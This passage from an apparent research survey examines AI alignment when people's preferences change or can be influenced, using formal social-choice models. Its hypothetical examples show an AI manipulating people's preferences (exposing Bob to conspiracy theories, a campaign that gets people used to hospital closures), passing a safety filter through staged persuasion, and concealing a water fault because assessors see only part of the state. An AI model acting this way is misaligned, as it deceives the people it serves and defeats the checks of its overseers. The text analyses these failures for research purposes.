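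The algorithms also take the probabilities of preference change as given. Parkes and Procaccia imagine MoveOn's staff sorting members by features such as "moderate" or "progressive" and assigning probabilities to each group, but they leave the details to others. In their view, even dividing members into a few coarse types would improve on how organizations like MoveOn decide now.

### Which axioms a planner can impose

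A policy that maximizes reward may be an unacceptable voting rule. For example, a designer with a favourite alternative would pick it every time, whatever the members think. Parkes and Procaccia therefore look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy chosen axioms.

An axiom is easy to impose if it rules out particular alternatives in each profile separately. Pareto optimality, for example, forbids the policy from picking y if everyone prefers x to y. Unanimity, which requires the policy to pick an alternative that everyone ranks first, also works this way, as does the requirement to pick a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The algorithm deletes the forbidden alternatives from each profile and finds the best policy that uses only the remaining ones. It runs in polynomial time if the numbers of alternatives and types are fixed and neither the reward nor the axiom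 depends on people's names. The designer can also impose several such axioms together.

Other axioms concern the policy as a whole. Ontoness requires that every alternative win in at least one profile, and nondictatorship requires that no single person get her first choice in every profile. Parkes and Procaccia give polynomial-time algorithms for both, but the resulting policies are optimal only for a given starting profile. For example, ontoness may force the designer to give up his favourite alternative in some profile. If he gives it up in profile A, a group that starts in A loses a reward immediately, while a group that starts in B may lose it much later or never, so the best profile for the exception depends on where the group starts.

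Checking for nondictatorship requires a search only when some type has a single member. If a type has two or more members and the policy treats them alike, none of them can be a dictator, because swapping any two members' rankings would leave the choice unchanged.

The axiom is weaker than its name suggests. A policy satisfies it by overruling a person in just one profile, even one that never occurs, so she may still get her way in every decision the group actually makes. Parkes and Procaccia acknowledge this problem and leave it open. They also leave open whether polynomial-time algorithms exist for other axioms about the whole policy, such as monotonicity, which requires that an alternative never lose because people ranked it higher.

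Like Berdoz and Wattenhofer, they assume a fixed population, arguing that in a large group the share of each type stays similar as members come and go. This argument is reasonable for an advocacy group over a few years, but weaker for a country over 64 years, because newcomers may belong to types that do not exist today.

### The dispute over unanimous preferences

Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, replace the rankings with utility functions, so the state records how much utility each person would get from each alternative. To work out what form the reward should take, they impose four axioms on how it ranks the alternatives within a profile. These axioms correspond to conditions that Berdoz and Wattenhofer place on rankings of social states, for utilities that have the same unit for everyone but not the same zero point.

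Kulkarni and Neth prove that a reward satisfies all four conditions if and only if it ranks the alternatives in each profile by the sum of people's utilities. Their theorem extends a classic result about one-off decisions to the social choice MDP and gives a planner a reason to add up utilities across people.

Kulkarni and Neth's theorem allows the reward to be any strictly increasing function of each year's total utility, so it leaves open how to add up utility across years. Two planners can therefore satisfy all four axioms and still pick different policies. Suppose one policy keeps average utility at 0.5 every year, and another alternates it between 0.9 and 0, starting with 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 5 and 4.74, so a planner who adds up the averages picks the steady policy. A planner who cubes each year's average first gets 1.25 and 3.84, and picks the alternating one.

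The axioms permit even more rewards than Kulkarni and Neth's formula does. A reward that counts every year spent in one profile ten times still satisfies the axioms, because the order of the alternatives within that profile stays the same. The formula rules this reward out because it applies the same function in every profile. The formula therefore needs a further assumption about how utilities in different profiles compare, although Kulkarni and Neth present it as equivalent to the axioms.

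Kulkarni and Neth disagree with Parkes and Procaccia mainly about Pareto optimality. Parkes and Procaccia consider it self-evident that a policy should never pick y when everyone prefers x, and they expect that MoveOn's members would be outraged if it did. Kulkarni and Neth reply that a policy with the best long-run results will sometimes pick y even when everyone prefers x.

Suppose x gives everyone a utility of 1 this year and 0 in every later year, while y gives everyone 0 this year and 1 in every later year. Everyone gets more from x this year, so a policy that obeys the Pareto axiom has to pick x. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, y is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 to each person and x is worth only 1, so the policy leaves each person 8 worse off. For any discount factor above 0.5, y is worth more than x.

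Part of the disagreement depends on what people are ranking. If they take all later years into account, everyone ranks y above x and the axiom permits y. The conflict remains if they rank only the immediate outcome, as MoveOn's members do when they say which cause they want next. Kulkarni and Neth grant that the axiom may be compelling for a sequence of votes, but not for a planner who aims for long-run welfare. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planner has that aim. Their own Pareto condition compares social states and does not restrict actions, so it allows their AI to make everyone worse off next year in exchange for larger gains later.

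Because the state in this example contains only utility functions, "0 in every later year" can only mean that x changes people so that no alternative satisfies them. Similarly, y is worth 9 because it makes people easy to please. Whether a planner should count such gains is a separate question, which depends on whose preferences have authority.

### When the response to a choice decides the winner

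*A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability* (Boutilier and Procaccia, 2012) uses social choice MDPs to explain existing voting rules. It starts from the idea, which goes back to Lewis Carroll, that an election should pick the alternative closest to being everyone's first choice. The result depends on how one measures distance. If any change to a person's ranking counts as a distance of 1, the closest alternative is the one with the most first places. If distance is the number of swaps between neighbouring alternatives, the closest alternative is the winner of the Borda count, which gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it.

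Boutilier and Procaccia turn these distances into probabilities of change. When the group picks an alternative, everyone who already ranks it first keeps her ranking. Anyone else either keeps hers or moves to the nearest ranking with that alternative on top. If that ranking is at distance d, she moves with probability

(1/d − (1 − γ)) / γ.

With γ = 0.9, this gives 1 at distance 1, 0.44 at distance 2 and 0.11 at distance 5. The reward is the number of people whose current first choice the group has picked. Boutilier and Procaccia prove that the optimal policies are then exactly the voting rules that pick the closest alternative, if γ is greater than 1 − 1/D, where D is the largest possible distance.

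In a group of five people, three rank a first, b second and c third, and the other two rank b first, c second and a third. Under the swap distance, a is four swaps away from being everyone's first choice and b is three. The group should pick b, even though a majority prefers a. Picking b satisfies two people in the first round and all five in each of the next nine, for a total of 2 + 9 × 5 = 47. Picking a satisfies three people in the first round, but the other two take longer to start ranking it first, so the expected total is 46. If any change of ranking has a distance of 1, everyone ranks the chosen option first from the second round on, and a is the better choice, by 48 to 47.

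The votes and the reward are the same in both cases, but the assumed response to the outcome differs. A planner who gets this response wrong may therefore pick the wrong alternative even if they know exactly what everyone wants today. Boutilier and Procaccia warn that the probabilities of preference change may be difficult or impossible to obtain. Their own result does not need real probabilities because they use the model to interpret voting rules, not to make decisions.

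### Fairness over time

A planner can also respond to changing preferences without predicting them. In *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer (2017) let people report in each round how much they value each alternative. The reports may change from round to round, and the planner knows only those made so far. The planner aims to maximise the product of everyone's total utility over all rounds, known as the long-run Nash welfare. This favours balanced outcomes, since the product is zero if anyone's total utility is zero.

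The order of multiplication and addition matters. Suppose two people face the same three alternatives in every round. The first alternative gives one person 3 and the other 0, the second does the reverse, and the third gives each person 1. A planner who maximizes the product within each round always picks the third. Alternating between the first two would give each person an average of 1.5 per round.

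Berdoz and Wattenhofer's objective has the same defect for some values of q, because it applies the welfare function to each year before adding up the years. Suppose two people can have utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reverse, or 0.4 each. At q = 0, welfare is 0.3 for either unequal option and 0.4 for the equal one, so an optimal AI picks the equal option every year. With γ = 0.9, this gives each person a discounted utility of 4. Taking turns would leave both better off, with 5.21 for the person who goes first and 4.79 for the other. At q = 1 this cannot happen, because the unequal options have the higher average. But that average is the same whoever gets the 0.9, so the AI has no reason to take turns.

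To share benefits over time, a planner has to track what each person has received. Freeman and colleagues study two simple algorithms that do this. The greedy algorithm picks the alternative that maximizes the product of people's accumulated utilities after the current round. Proportional Fair, an algorithm from computer networking, divides each person's valuation of an alternative by the utility she has already accumulated, and picks the alternative with the largest sum of these ratios.

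Suppose one person has accumulated 1 and another 3. Alternative a would add 2 for the first person and 3 for the second, and alternative b would add 3 and 1. The greedy algorithm compares 3 × 6 = 18 with 4 × 4 = 16 and picks a. Proportional Fair compares 2/1 + 3/3 = 3 with 3/1 + 1/3 = 3.33 and picks b, which adds more for the person who has less.

Neither algorithm needs probabilities of change, so both are much easier to use than a social choice MDP. Without those probabilities, however, they cannot plan for upcoming changes in preferences. The model also treats people's valuations as independent of earlier choices, so it allows for preference drift but not preference influence.

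Long-run Nash welfare also avoids comparisons between people. If someone doubles all her valuations in every round, the product doubles for every possible sequence of choices, so the best sequence stays the same. But each person has to use the same scale over time. If she doubles her valuations only from the fiftieth round on, they become larger relative to what she has accumulated, and both algorithms start to favour her.

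### Carrying the welfare guarantee over

No published work appears to extend Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee to changing preferences. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) has sections on how training on human feedback combines conflicting judgments, but none on judgments that change.

Formally, the extension is easy. Let the extended state be a pair (s, u), where s describes the material conditions of the society and u lists everyone's current utility functions. Define a new function for each person that takes her utility function from u and applies it to s:

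ū_i(s, u) = u_i(s)

This function never changes, since everything that can change is now in the state. The extended model is therefore a social Markov decision process with fixed utilities, and the existence theorem applies to it unchanged. The extended model has a vast number of states, but the theorem's bounds do not depend on that number. Lemma 6 uses only the range between the lowest and highest possible values, which stays the same. With γ = 0.9, ΔU = 1 and ε = 1, the limit on the divergence is still 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ and the planning horizon is still 64 years.

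In principle, the planner can then handle many alternatives and types, whereas Parkes and Procaccia need both to be few. But in practice, sampling a tree of futures whose size is a 700-digit number is no easier than listing all the profiles. For ten people and three alternatives, solving the 3,003 states exactly is far easier.

A harder problem is that the theorem now assumes the AI knows how well off a person will be in a predicted state under the preferences she holds by then. Today's assessors cannot report that. A woman of thirty can only guess how she will feel about hospital queues at seventy. The AI could do without her guess, because its world model has to predict her future utility function anyway. But then the AI would use people's reports only to learn what they want today and to train the world model. For every later year, it would estimate welfare from its own forecast of what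 people will want, without an independent check from the assessors.

The planner also has to know the current state, which now includes everyone's utility function over all possible social states. A person in a social choice MDP only has to rank a few alternatives, but here she would have to rate every possible social state. The planner would therefore have to infer most of her preferences from limited evidence.

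The assumption that utilities keep their meaning over time also becomes more demanding. With fixed utility functions, people only have to keep using their scale in the same way. If the functions change, someone has to decide whether a person who now rates the same life at 0.7 instead of 0.6 is better off or has merely begun to use higher numbers. Kulkarni and Neth's axioms do not help, because they do not relate one profile to another.

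### How accurately the AI must predict preferences

The world model now has to predict preferences as well as material conditions, and it must meet a much stricter condition on its accuracy. If N people change their preferences independently of each other, the divergence for the whole profile is the sum of the N individual divergences, so the average divergence per person must stay below the limit divided by N. In a country of ten million people, a limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ for the whole profile becomes 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ per person. If someone has a 50 percent chance of changing her mind about motorways, the model's estimate of that chance may be off by at most 0.000008 percentage points. Estimating the chance with a standard error that small would take about 40 trillion observations of people in the same situation.

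Sorting people into types reduces the number of states but does not necessarily relax this condition. Suppose all ten million people belong to one type and start with the same preferences. Each has a 50 percent chance of switching, but the model uses 50.01 percent. The planner needs to know only how many people switch, but that number distinguishes the two probabilities as well as the full profile does. On average, the model predicts 1,000 too many switches, while the actual number typically varies by about 1,600 by chance. The divergence is 0.2 in both cases, which is 1.6 million times the limit.

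Counting only total support helps if errors offset each other. The model might overstate how many people will switch from motorways to rail and also overstate how many will switch the other way. The divergence between its forecast and the true total support for each could then be small. The condition is also easier to meet if people change together. If everyone of a type reacts the same way to the same news, the divergence counts once per type rather than once per person.

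Symmetry in the welfare function matters more. At q = 1, each person contributes only 1/N of the total, so a small error about each person causes only a small error in welfare. In the example with 50.01 percent, average welfare next year is wrong by at most 0.0001 when ΔU = 1, however many people there are. The divergence, by contrast, measures how easily an observer could tell the forecast from the truth, and in a large population even a trivial error is easy to detect.

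A direct argument can therefore replace the one based on the divergence, though it needs stronger assumptions. Suppose the AI predicts material conditions perfectly, plans without sampling error and maximizes average utility. Suppose also that people change their preferences independently of each other and that their preferences do not affect material conditions. Let δ now be the largest error in any probability that the model assigns to one person's next preferences.

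One can then match the predicted population with the actual one so that, on average, at most a share δ of people differ. A person who differs can change the average by at most ΔU/N in each year, so the mismatch is worth at most δΔU/(1 − γ) in total. The same error arises again at each level of planning, which gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ). By Lemma 7, the AI's loss is then at most

2δΔU/(1 − γ)³.

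With γ = 0.9, ΔU = 1 and a permitted loss of 1, the model's error about each person can be at most 0.05 percentage points, whatever the size of the population. Getting a standard error that small would take a large but no longer absurd research programme, with about a million observations for each type of person, starting preference and action.

The assumption that people change independently is the least realistic. Opinions spread from person to person, as in Tomašev and colleagues' simulation, so a wrong forecast about one person leads to wrong forecasts about the people she influences. Preferences also affect material conditions, since people who come to like trains buy more tickets and may vote for more lines. In either case, a small error about each person can grow from year to year, and the bound holds only if there is a limit on how strongly people influence one another and their surroundings.

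## Choosing whose preferences count when the AI can change them

The extended model in the previous section scores each future state by the utility functions people will have when they live in it. Under that rule, the AI can raise welfare either by improving the country or by changing people so that they like it as it is. Even an AI that predicted every change of preference perfectly would need a further rule to determine whether the second kind of gain counts.

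In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model for comparing such rules. They assume that the AI already knows every preference a person could come to have and how each action would affect it, so none of the difficulties they find are due to the AI's ignorance. Their examples involve one person and an AI assistant, but they suggest that the model could also describe a society, with the changing preferences of the whole group in place of one person's.

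### One person, several reward functions

A dynamic reward MDP adds to an ordinary decision process a set of cognitive states, written θ, and a separate reward function R_θ for each of them. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how a person judges what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition probabilities

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

give the chance of each combination of next state and next cognitive state, so an action can change the world, the person, or both.

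The model allows any reward function to score any step, including steps at which the person holds a different one. This matters because people have views about lives they might lead with other preferences, so someone can object today to a future in which she is happily manipulated. The model therefore has no single total to maximize until somebody decides which function scores which step. Carroll and colleagues point out that making preferences part of the state does not remove this decision. Models that do so usually just score each step by the preferences the person holds at that step.

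In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. His rewards per step are:

| Who judges | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | +100 |

Over three steps, constant exposure is worth −300 by Bob's original views and +300 by a believer's, while doing nothing is worth +30 and −300 respectively. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have, as is the case here.

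If each step is scored by the views Bob holds at that step, exposure scores −100 once and then 100 at every later step. Over two steps this totals 0, less than the 20 from doing nothing. Over three steps it totals 100, compared with 30 from doing nothing, so the AI turns Bob into a believer. If the AI instead plans forever with a discount factor γ, it turns him into a believer whenever γ is above 0.55. At γ = 0.9, exposure is worth 800 and doing nothing is worth 100.

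### Influence and the planning horizon

Whether the AI influenced Bob depends on how his views would have developed otherwise. As a baseline, Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing. A policy influences a person if it changes the probability of any sequence of cognitive states compared with inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person. By this definition of influence, an AI that changes people's preferences by accident also influences them.

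Their theorem generalizes Bob's case to finite processes without randomness in which a person has two possible reward functions and can never return to the first after the AI has switched her to the second. Suppose some policy achieves a higher average reward per step after the switch than any policy can without it. Then the AI has an incentive to make the switch if its horizon is long enough and each step is scored by the preferences held at the time. The AI loses reward once by making the switch but gains from it at every later step. If a persuasion campaign reduces reward by 1,000 and then adds 1 per step, the AI makes up the loss after 1,000 steps.

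Discounting limits this effect. At γ = 0.9, an extra 1 in every future year, starting next year, is worth 9, so the same campaign would never be worthwhile. At γ = 0.99, it is worth 99. When a society gives more weight to its distant future, its AI has reason to run campaigns that involve larger losses.

Shortening the horizon does not remove all incentives for influence. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click will offer clickbait, which attracts readers now but loses their trust later. With a longer horizon, that loss of trust counts against clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also reward slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addictive use.

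Scoring each step by the person's current preferences can even lead the AI to do something she would reject under all her possible preferences. In another of the paper's examples, doing nothing gives 5 under one reward function and 25 under the other, while influence gives 0 and 20. Both functions favour doing nothing by 5. But with γ = 0.9, doing nothing forever is worth 50 when she starts with the first function, while constant influence is worth 0 + 0.9 × 200 = 180, because influence moves her to the function with the higher numbers and keeps her there. Subtracting 20 from all of that function's rewards leaves its ranking of the actions unchanged but removes the AI's gain from influence. The AI's choice therefore depends on comparing the person's utility levels before and after a change, and her ranking of the options cannot justify that comparison.

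### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which preferences to use when scoring each step. They propose two of these rules, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability").

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main fault | When only inaction passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | Favours making people easier to please | If influence costs more than it later brings, as with Bob over one or two steps |
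| Final reward | Those held at the end | Ignores all earlier objections | Not in Bob's case, where influence is optimal even over a single step |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Locks in early views and can make people miserable later | If the initial preferences reject every intervention |
| Natural shifts reward | Those that people would have held at that step under inaction | Cannot improve on that development, and can still lead to influence | If those preferences reject every intervention |
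| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, but the AI must not change how preferences develop | Rules out good influence along with bad | If every intervention changes preferences |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, for the next step only | Overlooks delayed harm | If current preferences reject the immediate effect of every intervention |
| Privileged reward | A single set that someone has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the set | If that set rejects every intervention |
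| ParetoUD | Every set that people could come to hold, each applied to all steps | One objection is enough to block a policy | If each alternative is worse than inaction by at least one set |

Initial reward is what Berdoz and Wattenhofer's original AI would maximize if preferences changed after a single survey. It can still be unsafe, even though the AI gains nothing merely from people changing their minds. If Bob starts out as a believer, the AI keeps him one. If he somehow recovers his old views, the AI exposes him to conspiracy theories again, against his current wishes. A new survey may not help, because if Bob is still a believer, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

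Maximizing initial reward can also lead the AI to change the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that maximizes his initial reward encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him writing, even though each step then has a reward of −10 under his new preferences.

A defender of real-time reward could argue that Bob should have reported a stronger objection if he cared about his whole future. Over 100 steps, he would have to rate the first exposure below −8,900 to prevent it. But a believer could then raise his own figure of +100, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

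ParetoUD avoids comparing the utility levels of different selves. A policy qualifies if every reward function that the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. The rule then excludes any qualifying policy if another does better under some reward function and no worse under the rest. It works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every version of Taylor considers indecision the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But such agreement is rare in the paper. ParetoUD chooses inaction in four of the paper's five main worked examples, and constrained real-time reward does so in all five.

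### Two readings of "aligned" in one society

The next example, which does not come from a published study, illustrates the same problem in a society of 100 people. The government can keep the status quo, which everyone rates at 0 per year, or adopt a new policy. Opponents rate each year under the policy at −1, and supporters rate each year at +1. Everyone opposes it at first. Each year of the policy converts 20 people, so after five years everyone supports it.

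The policy is worth −1 every year when judged by people's initial preferences, so its average discounted welfare is −10 with γ = 0.9. When judged by the preferences people hold at the time, its average welfare is −1 in the first year, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 over the next four years, and 1 in every year after that, for a discounted total of about +4.74.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer define alignment as maximizing expected discounted welfare, which gives one answer when preferences are fixed. In this society, the answer depends on which preferences are used to measure welfare. An AI that uses people's initial preferences keeps the status quo, while an AI that uses their preferences at the time adopts the policy. Each AI is aligned by its own measure of welfare but makes the worse choice by the other measure.

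Under the second reading, the AI's skill at persuasion affects whether the policy is worth adopting. If the policy converted only five people a year, its total would be −2.09, and the AI would reject it. At ten people a year, the total is +1.72. The policy and what opponents and supporters think of it are the same in both cases.

Giving more weight to the badly off does not change the AI's choice. To use the other power means, we can rescale the utilities so that opponents rate the policy at 0, supporters rate it at 1 and everyone rates the status quo at 0.5. The status quo is then worth 5. If q is zero or negative, a single opponent reduces welfare to 0, so the policy yields 0 for the first five years and 1 a year after that. It is still worth 5.90. At q = 1 the policy is worth 7.37, and higher values of q increase its value further.

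An AI that surveys people every year and treats their answers as permanent would reject the policy in this society. More generally, it would reinforce whichever majority it started with. In a society with 60 supporters, average welfare under the policy would be +0.2 by current preferences, so the AI would adopt the policy and go on to convert the other 40. With 40 supporters, it would keep the status quo.

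Applying ParetoUD to the society as a whole leaves only the status quo. Average preferences can take six forms, one for each possible number of supporters (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100). In three of them, the policy ranks below the status quo, and any one of these would be enough to block it.

Tomašev and colleagues present their simulation as extending this research from single users to populations. But they determine in advance which changes are improvements by assigning best values to each user, and the society in this example has no such standard.

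### How a ruined country can pass the safety test

An AI that can change preferences can also defeat the safety filter. The earlier sections used γ = 0.9, utilities between 0 and 1, and a floor of 5, so an action must be worth at least 5.5 + α to pass. Suppose people rate their country at 0.6 and would rate it at 0.2 if most of its hospitals closed. By these ratings, closing the hospitals is worth 2, far below the threshold.

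Now suppose the AI's messages would help people get used to the closures within a year, and they would rate the country at 0.9 from then on. Suppose also that no campaign could improve people's opinion of the hospitals while they still use them. In the extended model, closing the hospitals is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3, and keeping them open is worth 6. If α is 1, the threshold is 6.5, so the filter allows the closures and forbids keeping the hospitals open.

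The original filter, which scores future states by today's preferences, would reject the closures at first. But if the AI surveys people every year, a black-box policy can get the same result in two steps. It first proposes a campaign against hospitals that leaves the hospitals unchanged. Today's assessors rate the resulting state at 0.6, so the campaign is worth 6 and passes if α is at most 0.5. A year later, assessors who believe the campaign rate a country without hospitals at 0.9. Closing the hospitals is now worth 9 and also passes.

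A stricter filter could require each action to pass under the original ratings as well as the current ones. It would block the closures in both versions, because they are worth only 2 by the original ratings. But it would also let the first generation veto anything it disliked, even if every later generation had good reasons to want it.

### Older answers from philosophy and economics

Philosophers studied this problem before AI researchers did, in decisions that change the person who makes them, such as whether to have a child. L. A. Paul argued that such decisions have no rational basis, because the standards for judging them change with the decision. Richard Pettigrew disagreed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), arguing that a person should give a weight to the utility function of each of her selves and choose the option with the highest weighted average.

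In the conversion example, the policy has a value of −10 under an opponent's utility function and +10 under a supporter's. Pettigrew's rule therefore recommends the policy if the supporter's function gets more than half the weight. Choosing the weights is harder, especially for a supporter who will exist only if the government adopts the policy.

Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's theory as a significant step forward but raise two objections. First, a person who chooses new weights at each decision may make inconsistent plans. For example, someone who always gives 0.6 to her present self and 0.4 to her other self values the policy at −2 when she opposes it and at +2 when she supports it. Second, they doubt that the weights can be separated from the utilities. Bob's rating of −100 for exposure may already reflect how little he cares about being a happy believer.

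The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker looked for a way to compare welfare without choosing between selves, beginning with *Notes on Endogenous Change of Tastes* (1971). In his approach, one situation counts as better than another if people can get to it from the other through a series of steps, each of which they approve of by the tastes they have at the time. This works only if such a series never leads back to where it started. Von Weizsäcker argued that, under some technical conditions, this requirement is met if tastes are adaptive, meaning that people who would choose a change in advance still prefer it once they are used to it.

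The condition excludes cases like this one. A town has 2 parks and 6 clinics, and its residents always care most about whichever they have fewer of. They agree to a plan for 3 parks and 2 clinics because it gives them another park. Clinics are now scarcer, so they next agree to 3 clinics and 1 park. They approved both steps, but the town has lost half its parks and half its clinics. An AI that gave them what they wanted each year would halve both again every two years. If their tastes were adaptive, residents who had chosen 3 parks and 2 clinics would still prefer them to the original arrangement.

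Von Weizsäcker's approach therefore shows that welfare comparisons can still be meaningful when tastes change. But it does not settle the conversion example, because opponents would reject the policy and supporters would refuse to give it up. A patient planner might also find a series of small, popular steps to a situation that people would have refused at the outset. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster criticized von Weizsäcker's assumptions for leaving open whose perspective should count and when a planner becomes paternalistic.

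In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster treats adaptive preferences as suspect. The title refers to the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. People adapt this way without intending to, unlike someone who deliberately works on her own character. If people stop wanting hospitals because they have none, their contentment is weak evidence that they are well off, and a welfare measure based on their ratings will miss the loss.

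But not all adaptation is a mistake. Someone who can no longer run may come to love swimming and be right to value it. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), Donald Bruckner argues that many such preferences are rational, and that the person's own endorsement distinguishes them from the fox's dislike of grapes it can't reach. This test is less useful when an AI has caused the change, because the AI may have caused the endorsement too.

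### When influence is legitimate

Refusing all influence on preferences would rule out much of what people value. Schools change what their pupils care about, and therapy often aims to change what a patient wants. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main reason to build AI tutors and therapy chatbots.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that an AI cannot avoid influencing people's preferences. They cite psychological research suggesting that people form many preferences while they act, use tools and deal with others, so anything that structures these activities also shapes what people want. They also point out that institutions often change preferences on purpose, for example through moral education and treatment for addiction. Feminist scholars and scholars of race add that preferences formed under inequality may reflect the unequal conditions. If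 so, an AI that leaves everyone's preferences alone helps preserve those conditions.

The usual reply is that manipulators can say the same things, so we need a test to distinguish teachers from propagandists. Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves the person better off in her own judgement afterwards. Bob's conversion passes this test, because as a believer he is glad of it. Pettigrew replied in 2022 that the person should agree both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends his condition to whole policies and excludes Bob's conversion. But it also excludes teaching arithmetic to a child who hates it now and will later be grateful for the lessons.

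Another of the paper's examples suggests why tests of this kind fail. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge, but once she has energy she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give this example the same numbers and transition probabilities as Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, but no formula that uses only those numbers can treat the two cases differently.

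The relevant difference must therefore be something missing from the numbers, such as whether the AI gave honest reasons or whether the person can easily change her mind again. A dynamic reward MDP represents a person's views on this only indirectly, through her ratings of states and actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions also rate the change from one reward function to another. Bob could then object to how he became a believer, separately from what he thinks of conspiracy theories. But a believer might rate the change differently, so we would still have to decide whose rating counts.

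### Limits on how far an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran build on dynamic reward MDPs but reject ParetoUD, because they expect it to recommend inaction in most real situations. They propose that an AI should maximize its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints. It must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. She must endorse the course of events when she looks back on it. The AI must not move her preferences too far from what they would otherwise have become, and it must not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind them. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

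The third constraint, bounded influence, is the most precise. Let π be the AI's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. The influence at time t is the distance between the preferences expected under each:

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] )

The sum of these distances over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and no single distance may exceed a limit δ_max.

In the conversion example, one can measure influence as the change in the share of supporters from the status quo. This distance is 0 in the first year, then 0.2, 0.4, and so on up to 1. With δ_max = 0.25, the policy breaks the limit in the third year. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the total change from the status quo at any one time. Converting one person a year would break it too, after 26 years. A speed limit would compare each year with the one before. At 0.25 a year, it would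 allow the policy to convert everyone in five years.

The budget is also stricter than it looks, because a permanent change uses up part of it every year. Over 64 years, a budget of 1 lets the AI permanently convert fewer than two people in 100. The formula can also miss polarization, because it compares expected preferences. If a policy is equally likely to push a moderate person to either of two opposite extremes, her expected preferences stay the same, and the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence, because it compares the probabilities of all possible developments.

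The other constraints still leave gaps. The AI uses people's final preferences to assess whether they endorse what happened, so the conversion policy passes once everyone supports it. The constraint on factual errors would stop an AI from winning people over with conspiracy theories. But it does not cover moral disagreement, and an AI could satisfy it while presenting only the facts that favour its policy.

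Kanwal and Tran offer their proposal as a starting point. They leave open the size of the budget and the other limits, how to measure distance between preferences, and which baseline to use, though they suggest minimal intervention for some uses and a human tutor for education. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences already involve addiction or discrimination. Their equations describe one person. Kanwal and Tran expect the problem to become harder when people influence each other, because the AI then has to plan for everyone's preferences together.

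For a government, even the baseline of no intervention is unclear, since keeping last year's tax rate is as much a decision as changing it. The choice of baseline can also reverse what counts as influence. Once everyone in the conversion example supports the policy, continuing it may look like the neutral option. With that baseline, if people would return to their old views without the policy, ending it would count against the AI's influence budget.

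## Asking people to judge states they see only in part

The AI in the previous section could raise its welfare scores by changing what people want. Even if preferences stay fixed, it can raise the scores by changing what people see. Berdoz and Wattenhofer rule this out by assuming that assessors see the whole predicted state. Without that assumption, assessors can only rate a state by how good it looks to them, so they will rate some plans higher than they deserve.

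### What a report measures

Let o stand for everything an assessor learns about a predicted state, for instance from a written summary. Several states may fit the same summary. Her belief, b(s | o), is the probability she gives to each of them, and the simplest model of her report is her expected utility under that belief:

r(o) = Σ b(s | o) u(s)

where the sum runs over all the states she considers possible. If the summary contains everything she cares about, she reports her actual utility. If it leaves something out, her report also depends on how she rates states that would fit the same summary but are not going to happen.

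Suppose a water network has a fault that will slowly contaminate the supply, and the AI must either repair the fault or conceal it. All residents have the same utilities and beliefs. Repair gives everyone a utility of 0.7, after accounting for years of roadworks and higher bills. The residents see the roadworks but cannot tell whether the fault is fully repaired. They think it equally likely that it is and that part of it remains. They would rate a partial repair at 0.5, so they report 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6.

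Concealing the fault gives every resident an outcome worth 0.4, but they see nothing unusual. They think there is an 80 percent chance that the network is sound, which they would rate at 0.9, and a 20 percent chance that it has a hidden fault, which they would rate at 0.4, so they report 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

The AI estimates welfare at 0.8 for concealing the fault and 0.6 for repairing it, so it conceals the fault. If the choice is permanent and γ = 0.9, the AI expects total welfare of 8, but the residents get 4. The repair would have given them 7. With the earlier floor of 5 and a margin α of 1, the safety filter requires an estimated value of 6.5, so it permits the concealment and blocks the repair.

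Asking more people would not change the average reports, which would still be 0.8 and 0.6 even if the AI asked all ten million people in a country.

Averaging many reports removes most of the error when people make mistakes independently. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 10,000 independent reports is typically wrong by 0.003. But people who read the same newspapers and official summaries tend to make some of the same mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of just 0.1, the average of 10,000 reports is typically wrong by about 0.095, the same as the average of ten independent reports. The AI would barely reduce this error by asking more people.

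### Why feedback rewards good appearances

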